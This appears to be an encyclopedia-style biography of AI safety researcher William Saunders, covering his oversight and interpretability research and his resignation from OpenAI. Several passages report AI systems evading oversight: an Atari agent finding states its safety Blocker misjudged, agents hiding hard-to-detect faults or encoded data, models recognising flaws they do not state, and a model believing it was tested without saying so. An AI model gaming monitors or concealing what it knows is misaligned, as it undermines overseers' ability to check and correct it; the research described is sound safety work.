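# William Saunders: AI safety researcher and OpenAI whistleblower

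## Education and early safety research, to 2020

William Saunders is a computer scientist who has worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He was at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 until he resigned in February 2024. He later signed an open letter on AI employees' right to warn the public and testified to the US Senate. Before OpenAI, he spent several years working on how people can supervise a machine that works too fast for them, or on problems too large for them to check.

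In his *Oral Testimony* to a Senate committee, Saunders (2024) recalled training for years in high school for an international computer science competition. According to *William Saunders*, a staff page of METR, the AI evaluation group he later joined, he took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo and then worked as a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a donor-funded research organisation. He was also a fellow in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. He was at Ought by February 2020, when he gave the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020).

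During these years Saunders worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. Its errors are harmless in a video game but can kill someone if it is driving a car.

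### Trial without Error

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Girish Sastry, Owain Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller asked whether an agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. Saunders, Sastry and Evans listed Oxford as their university, and Stuhlmüller listed Stanford. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet that standard, because the agent learns that an action is bad only by trying it or something like it.

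Their remedy is to have a person watch the game and review each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Otherwise the action goes through. The computer records each game state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then takes over from the person, and the game returns to full speed. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless move, so the researchers tuned the Blocker to err towards blocking too much.

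They tried this on three Atari games. An agent's death in a game does no real harm, so they had to choose what to count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment, so the overseers, Saunders and Sastry, didn't need to be skilled at the games.

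Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000 but did not eliminate them.

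The trouble in Road Runner came from a flaw in the game's scoring. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the Coyote, its pursuer, killed it. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike anything in its training data. In effect, the agent's random exploration had become a search for situations the Blocker would misjudge. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the human overseer's labeling errors in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20.

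The researchers also tested letting the agent make mistakes and punishing it heavily. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the largest reward an agent could collect in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone is no longer punished there, so it gradually forgets to avoid the zone and enters it again.

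To check this explanation, the team counted how often an agent attempted a forbidden move with the Blocker in place. The ordinary agent, which kept learning and chose its moves partly at random, made 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing only the randomness raised the rate to 0.079. Stopping only the learning lowered it to 0.003, and removing both lowered it to zero. Continued learning was therefore the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden move fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

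A Blocker that never retires deals with forgetting, but somebody has to train it first. Saunders and colleagues wrote the cost as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

where C is the time a person spends watching, t_human is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But ρ was low only because a beginner blunders into the zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the experiment started with an agent that careful, the same sum would have come to 9.6 million seconds, about 110 days of unbroken watching, to teach a classifier that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

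A better agent can make the overseer's job longer because it supplies fewer examples of what to block. Dangers that are rare or take long to reach also lengthen the job. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and the team estimated that overseeing it would take at least a year of human time. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments. They suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, which lowers ρ, and classifiers that learn from fewer examples, which lowers N_cat. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, though the program making the call would have to catch every new kind of danger.

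The evidence for the method's successes is thin because it comes from three games whose dangers were chosen for being easy to spot. The pessimistic conclusion about cost is better supported, because those conditions favoured the method. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that techniques that do not need a person watching would be preferable. He thought one principle might survive, that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

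Later researchers have tried to get more out of each intervention. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2017 paper, describes a method in which a person takes the controls of a simulated car whenever the agent drives badly. The algorithm gives the person's action a value of +1 and the overridden action −1, then spreads those values to the rest of the agent's driving. In one simulator, the agent trained for 40,000 steps, crashed about 77 times and afterwards completed 86 per cent of its test drives. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained for a million steps, crashed about 1,740 times and completed 70 per cent. Crashes per step were about the same, so the first agent crashed less because its training was shorter. The method still assumes that people are "available and attentive throughout the entire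 training". *UniIntervene* (2026), on robots that learn by handling real objects, comes closer to the Blocker because a trained model determines when to step in, and people handle the cases it cannot recover.

### Informed oversight

Overseeing a Pong paddle takes only patience, but in other tasks an overseer can look directly at the agent's work and still not see what is wrong with it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this as the informed oversight problem, and Taylor (2016) made it one of eight topics in a research agenda for MIRI. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must write an original essay from the books in a large library. The overseer has time to open only a few of the books, so the agent can copy from the others undetected.

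In May 2017 Saunders posted links on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as William_S, to three short notes on the problem. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, he borrowed the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham's idea that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it has to be. In principle, very little checking is enough if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an overseer opens a few books at random and catches a copied essay one time in a thousand. If an essay that passes earns 1 point, a fine of 1,000 points makes copying a losing bet, because the expected return is 0.999 − 1, slightly below zero.

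The note describes what goes wrong when the agent is unsure whether its work breaks the rule. The agent might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare exist that it could copy one by accident. It would also have a reason to prefer faults that are hard to detect. The scheme also needs an agent that models the odds and the fine correctly, and the Pong results of the same year give reason to doubt that it would, since agents there forgot large penalties that were not even rare. In another note, *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders sketched an experiment in which an agent is supposed to remove a sensitive fact from some data but has an incentive to leave it there in a form that only the agent can decode.

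### Iterated amplification

Scalable oversight is alignment researchers' term for methods that let people judge AI work too long or too hard for them to check unaided. From 2018, Saunders worked mainly on one such method proposed by Christiano, iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a model to imitate the result, and copies of that model become the assistants for the next round, in which the person can take on something harder. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019. A person who cannot do that multiplication in the time allowed could ask one assistant for 351 × 5000 and another for 351 × 19, then add the two answers.

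The method is meant for tasks on which people can solve easy cases but cannot demonstrate or reward superhuman performance. Its safety depends a good deal on who the person is and how much they see. Saunders took up this point in April 2018 in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He first explained that, on his reading, Christiano claimed only that the method would yield an aligned agent about as capable as some known unaligned one, not that the agent would never take a catastrophic action or misunderstand a command.

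Saunders then distinguished between two versions of the overseer that readers had been confusing. A "high bandwidth" overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever the task contains. This version is easy to picture and close to something developers could build, but it is open to attack. An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail might turn one overseer against the system's purpose, and that overseer could pass the input on to the others. Using more copies of the overseer makes it more likely that one of them goes wrong.

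Christiano's answer was the "low bandwidth" overseer, who sees only inputs from a set small enough for researchers to verify that none of them is an attack. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders equated these figures with about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English text, respectively. He also pointed out that if the set is finite, researchers could write down the overseer's response to every input and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table, so any doubt that a lookup table could do the job applies equally to the low-bandwidth overseer.

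This weakens much of the method's appeal, which was that the AI would learn reasoning, including common sense, from humans. People have knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole task. With a ten-word window, researchers would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, even about tricky philosophical questions, and the AI would learn from that. Christiano thought the loss was tolerable. He had played a game in which two debaters argue over what an image shows, making simpler and simpler claims until the judge has to look at only a single pixel, and he believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Saunders became "more nervous" about whether the approach would work, but was still hopeful that it would produce useful ideas.

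In February 2019 he returned to the problem by examining HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's idealised version of amplification, in which a human can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. The humans can be imagined as well-meaning people hired online, who each answer a small question with no special preparation. Saunders argued that this version does not give enough reason to expect safety, since these people could hand control to an unsafe process without noticing. He described two alternatives. In one, a team of safety researchers writes out in advance how to handle 100 million possible queries. In the other, the team writes a manual and trains the hired people to follow it. In both, careful design could catch what an unprepared worker would miss. A reader objected that researchers would again have to foresee every critical problem of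 reasoning before building the system, which amplification was supposed to spare them. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that people with a manual can at least cope with small surprises, such as a typing error in a question.

These ideas had not yet been tested much. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed three projects to test them. One would compare a model that learns to break problems down with a model trained directly on answers, using high-school mathematics. Another would train neural networks on the internal steps of computer programs. Saunders's next experiment used people instead of models.

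### Ought's experiment with human judges

Amplification rests on the assumption that many people who each see a small piece of a problem can together get the whole right. Saunders was first author of *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), which tested a version of this assumption. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument but not the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

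The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 they also saw the layer of subclaims. The researchers cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth they picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

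| Depth | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | Recall (true claims accepted) | Accuracy (all verdicts that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Splitting the work up therefore beat guessing, but by a modest margin that depended heavily on settings the researchers had chosen after seeing the data. When they accepted a depth-2 step if the 25th percentile of its judgments exceeded 50 per cent, precision dropped to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, although amplification depends on deeper splitting being worthwhile. Ought's staff wrote the claims and had been told to make them suit depth-2 arguments.

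One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only those words could easily agree. The review made it clear that the characters were adults, but only through scattered remarks that would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. In eight of the nine false claims that got through at the 25th-percentile setting, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

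A depth-2 verdict on one claim about a single-page review also took about 32 human judgments, on top of the two experts' work, and Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The team's proposed fixes, such as larger trees and rebuttals with explanations, would all have required more human time, which had run out in the Atari work. At OpenAI, Saunders later helped develop a way for a language model to write the objections instead.

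## Research at OpenAI, 2021 to 2024

Saunders joined OpenAI's Alignment team in 2021. According to his LessWrong profile, William_S, he first helped develop critiques, in which a language model writes down what is wrong with an answer. He then worked on using one language model to explain the parts of another, and finally managed a team of four that studied how those parts work together.

### Critiques

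Developers often train language models on people's judgments of their answers. If the judges miss a certain kind of mistake, training won't correct it, and the model may learn to write answers that look good but are wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues tried giving the judges model-written criticisms of the answers. Saunders, Catherine Yeh and Jeff Wu contributed equally to the work. Their approach assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding one, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

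The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Hired labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. Labelers then criticised the model's summaries, and the team trained a new model to write both summaries and critiques. Over several rounds, the team also taught it to judge whether a summary has any flaw and whether a critique is valid and helpful, and to rewrite a summary in response to a critique. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary named Minecraft.

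The researchers tested whether the critiques helped by asking labelers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Those who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws, mostly by adopting the model's critiques, and they edited only 15 per cent of the ones they adopted.

That alone could mean that labelers were accepting whatever the model proposed. The researchers therefore included deliberately misleading summaries, written by labelers who had recorded the flaw hidden in each. Labelers working alone found the flaw 27 per cent of the time, and those with the model's help found it 45 per cent of the time. The labelers who wrote these summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, against 73 per cent for unassisted labelers, so the extra critiques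 were about as sound as the rest. Many of the extra critiques were minor, and most of the model's critiques concerned something that the summary had left out. The judges in Ought's experiment had also failed because of missing evidence, as they never saw the whole film review.

This task was easy enough for a labeler to do unaided in about ten minutes, but help matters most on tasks people cannot do alone. The model had also learned only by imitating labelers, so it was unlikely to find a flaw that none of them would have noticed.

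More capable models write summaries that are harder to fault. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaws rose from under 15 per cent for the weakest models to over 30 per cent for the strongest. Oversight would get harder if models improved faster at writing summaries than at criticising them. In the experiment the opposite happened, and stronger models more often wrote a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries. The team saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and even the best model's critiques were substantially less helpful than human critiques.

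Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model recognises flaws that it does not point out. They compared three ways of getting a summary:

- **Generation:** the model writes one summary.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two and criticises each, and a person keeps the one with the less serious flaw.

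Discrimination gave better summaries than critique, so the model's ratings reflected something that its written criticisms left out. This gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. Discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and on a reading test.

A model may be better at discrimination than at critique without leaving out errors it has found. Saunders and colleagues noted that it might instead recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor. They also acknowledged that critiques cannot help when a model cannot put the problem into words, which may be a core difficulty of alignment. For later work they suggested harder tasks with more objective answers, such as coding. OpenAI took up coding in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), published after Saunders had left.

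### Explaining neurons

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to find information that its output doesn't reveal. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number for each token, called its activation. One neuron might have high activations on the names of cities and activations near zero elsewhere. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading examples themselves, which is impractical for a large model.

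Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, had the idea of using GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, to explain neurons in language models. According to the contribution statement in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), Saunders devised the first method of testing the explanations, and he and Wu led the project. The project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

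The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). In the second step, called simulation, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, a program scores the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially a correlation, so it is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

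Suppose a neuron is active only on full stops that end a sentence, and GPT-4 explains it as "full stops". For the text "Dr. Smith left.", the simulation would predict an activation of 10 on both full stops and 0 on the three words. The neuron's actual activation would be 10 on the last full stop and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations would be about 0.61, whereas the explanation "full stops that end a sentence" would have scored 1.

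In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when a more capable model did the explaining, but people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The method also worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

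Even a high score shows only that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of the sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations by checking whether each neuron was active on all the text its explanation described and on nothing else, and whether it had the causal role the explanation implied. The paper found high error rates even for the most confident explanations, and little or no causal effect.

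When the work came out in May 2023, Saunders told TechCrunch that the aim was to anticipate problems with an AI system and to "know that we can trust what the model is doing". Slashdot's repost of the interview, *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, gives his title as interpretability team manager. OpenAI acknowledged that such techniques had a long way to go before they could reveal behavior like dishonesty.

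### From neurons to circuits

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, and the Alignment team became part of it. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, covers the plan. The team wanted to work out within four years how to align AI systems smarter than people. It would first build a trustworthy AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use that AI to solve the rest of the problem. The neuron project fitted this plan because it already gave part of a researcher's work to a model. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

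Saunders's group of four studied features, the patterns or concepts that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A feature may be spread over many neurons, and some neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. To separate features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the first network's activations using a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one feature.

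The group's work led to a tool that OpenAI released on 12 March 2024, less than four weeks after Saunders resigned. The release note, *Transformer Debugger* (2024), lists him as one of eleven contributors. A user can investigate why a model produced one word rather than another, or why an attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) focused on a particular word. The tool finds the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder units that contributed to that behavior, shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them.

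The user can also alter the model's activations partway through a run and see whether the answer changes, without writing code. This gives evidence about what a component does, which the simulation scores could not provide. The tool was for small models, and InfoQ (2024) noted that it came with software for running GPT-2.

In its demonstration videos, OpenAI examined how GPT-2 completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers had already proposed a circuit that produces the answer, "Mary". A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that is mainly responsible for its output on a task.

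Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test whether such a circuit is right. In the usual test, they disable everything outside the circuit and check how far the model still prefers the right answer. For the sentence about Mary, the score is

faithfulness = (F_Mary − F_John) / (M_Mary − M_John) × 100

where M is the number the full model assigns to each name as a possible next word, and F is the same number when only the circuit works normally. A score of 100 means that the circuit prefers Mary by as much as the full model does. Below 0, it prefers John.

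Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, had measured a score of 87. But researchers can disable a component in several ways. They can set its output to zero, replace it with the component's average output over many similar sentences, or swap in its output from one other sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They can also disable whole components or only the connections between them, and do so at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

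These choices greatly changed the score. Swapping in outputs from another sentence gave lower scores than using averages, and disabling connections gave much higher scores than disabling whole components. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, which disables connections and treats each word position separately, had a median score well over 100. Other versions gave scores below 0.

The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margin for the right name is 4 points in one sentence and 1 in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Adding the margins first gives 5 points for both, a score of 100. Scoring each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the actual data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual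 sentences.

To find out whether one way of testing is the correct one, the researchers used tiny networks that a program builds from a known algorithm, so that the right circuit should be known in advance. One of these networks reads a string of characters and gives, at each point, the proportion so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so the connection seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another string, because nothing changes. But setting the value to zero destroys the information about position, which makes the connection seem essential.

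Earlier researchers had used such networks to test three programs that search for circuits automatically. None got a perfect score, but the programs searched by swapping values, while the reference circuits used for scoring assumed that values were set to zero. When Miller and colleagues scored the programs against reference circuits based on swapping, all three were perfect.

The correct circuit therefore depends partly on the test. A researcher should set values to zero to include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name at all, but use averages to study only how it picks the right name. Miller and colleagues advised researchers to describe their tests exactly and to report the worst cases along with the average. Scores have remained hard to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reported circuit scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where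 1 means a perfect match.

### The methods since 2024

The poor scores of 2023 fitted a common view that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, once held that view but has changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he recalled that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in the OpenAI project had counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

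He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions have extended a single function. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". His figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one function and how much weight weak activations are given.

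Other work has given the idea some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted. One of its tests was simulation, which Saunders devised for the 2023 project. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than programs trained on labeled examples.

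Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Both comments appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron is clear, explaining a single word can therefore take far more of them in a larger model.

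Some leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Chughtai co-wrote, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that can help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output.

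A newer Anthropic method develops the idea behind the simulation test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put a network's activations into words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Wu and Dan Mossing, who had worked on the 2023 project, are among its co-authors. The OpenAI project compared predicted and real activations to grade explanations that GPT-4 had already written, while the newer method uses a similar comparison to train the model that writes the explanations.

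When Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. They checked these cases by other means because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Saunders and colleagues had tried to measure such unstated knowledge in 2022 by comparing a model's ratings with its critiques. Lindsey's team now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

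## Resignation and the right-to-warn letter, 2023 to 2024

Towards the end of his time at OpenAI, Saunders came to doubt that the company's leaders would make good decisions about dangerous models. He explained why in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay from August 2024, six months after he left. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Saunders wrote that he had seen warning signs in how leaders handled existing models, and that he had proposed ideas to those in power and felt ignored. He did not specify the models or the proposals, so his own account is the only evidence for these claims.

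### The dispute over Critical models

He was more specific about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating the dangerous capabilities of its models and deciding what each rating requires. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023. Its ratings ran from Low to Critical and covered cyberattacks, persuasion, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous action. A Critical model might find and exploit flaws in all software, or help someone create a new germ that could kill millions. It might also do AI research unaided and so set off runaway self-improvement, or be persuasive enough to control nation states.

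According to Saunders, the first internal draft described these dangers but left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical. During the discussion, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether releasing one might sometimes be right.

A company could have reasons to release a dangerous model. A model that can break into any system can also find security holes before an attacker does, and the company may believe that a less careful rival is about to release something similar. Saunders was disturbed that OpenAI would be putting the rest of the world at risk on its own judgment. He and several colleagues argued that the company should commit to not releasing High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk.

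OpenAI made that commitment, and Saunders gave it some credit. Under the published version, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated High or lower. The published rules confirm how the dispute ended, but the evidence for the earlier draft and the executive's question comes from Saunders's own account.

He was still uncomfortable about who would apply the rules. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would advise on whether a model was safe enough to release, but the chief executive could overrule it, and Saunders saw no clear role for outsiders. The published version gave the board of directors the right to reverse the leadership's decisions. A month before publication, though, the board had tried to remove the chief executive and failed.

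### The board crisis and his resignation

The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board. Saunders concluded that the old board had been unable to govern. He also stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders were acting in good faith, though he gave no details.

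Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. He had planned to leave mostly quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it was worth staying.

In July 2024, Saunders explained his resignation on a podcast hosted by the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said that during his three years at OpenAI he had sometimes asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. The Apollo engineers tried to predict what could go wrong and built in enough redundancy to cope with failures. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew got home by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. The Titanic's builders had also worked on safety, and its watertight compartments gave it a reputation for being unsinkable, but it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

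Saunders wanted OpenAI to take every reasonable precaution in developing AGI, though he did not expect it to eliminate all risk. He thought its leaders were putting newer, shinier products first. He told Kantrowitz that he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI".

The comparison conveys Saunders's judgment but gives outsiders little to check it against. His view had support from Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, just before OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" some weeks before Saunders used similar words. As a leader of the team, Leike was well placed to know, but Saunders may have been echoing him.

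### The exit agreements

Saunders dropped his plan to leave OpenAI quietly because of the papers it gave departing employees. They included a non-disparagement agreement, in which employees promised never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024.

The pressure to sign came from equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested over time, and employees normally keep vested equity after leaving. But under OpenAI's terms, a former employee who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose it. Saunders put the amount at stake in the millions of dollars. He also wrote that OpenAI had kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate.

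His first public statement about leaving, in early May, was accordingly brief. Posting as William_S on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed his roles at OpenAI and the date of his resignation but gave no reason. Readers asked why he had left and why he was posting now. One reply was "No comment", and another reader guessed that a secrecy agreement barred him from even mentioning the agreement. Piper's report two weeks later showed that OpenAI did use such agreements.

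The day after the report, Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The signatures made his explanation harder to accept, though they do not prove that he had read the clause. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had in turn promised not to disparage them.

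Saunders acknowledged these changes but pointed out that they came only after the story was public and the company was under heavy pressure. He could not imagine that an organisation fit to make decisions about AGI would write such agreements in the first place. The agreements also made his earlier worry about the Safety Advisory Group more serious. If a member of the group objected to releasing a dangerous model, the company could overrule the objection, fire the member, and use the member's equity to get them to sign an agreement not to discuss the matter with the public or the government. People outside OpenAI might then never learn that a safety adviser had objected.

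He gave no example of this happening. But he said that by August 2024, many or all of the people who had argued alongside him against releasing Critical models had left OpenAI. The company had also moved the head of its Preparedness team to other work, in circumstances he called unclear.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Saunders and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names.

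According to the letter, AI companies had information that others did not about what their models could do, how well the safeguards worked, and how likely various kinds of harm were. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

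The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The dispute over the Preparedness Framework is an example. As far as Saunders knew, no law in 2024 would have stopped a company from releasing a model rated Critical. An employee who exposed such a release would have been revealing a breach of company policy, and so might have had no legal protection.

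The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- **No gagging:** a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- **An anonymous channel:** current and former employees could raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation without revealing who they were.
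- **Open criticism:** they could also raise these concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- **No retaliation as a last resort:** a company would not punish someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

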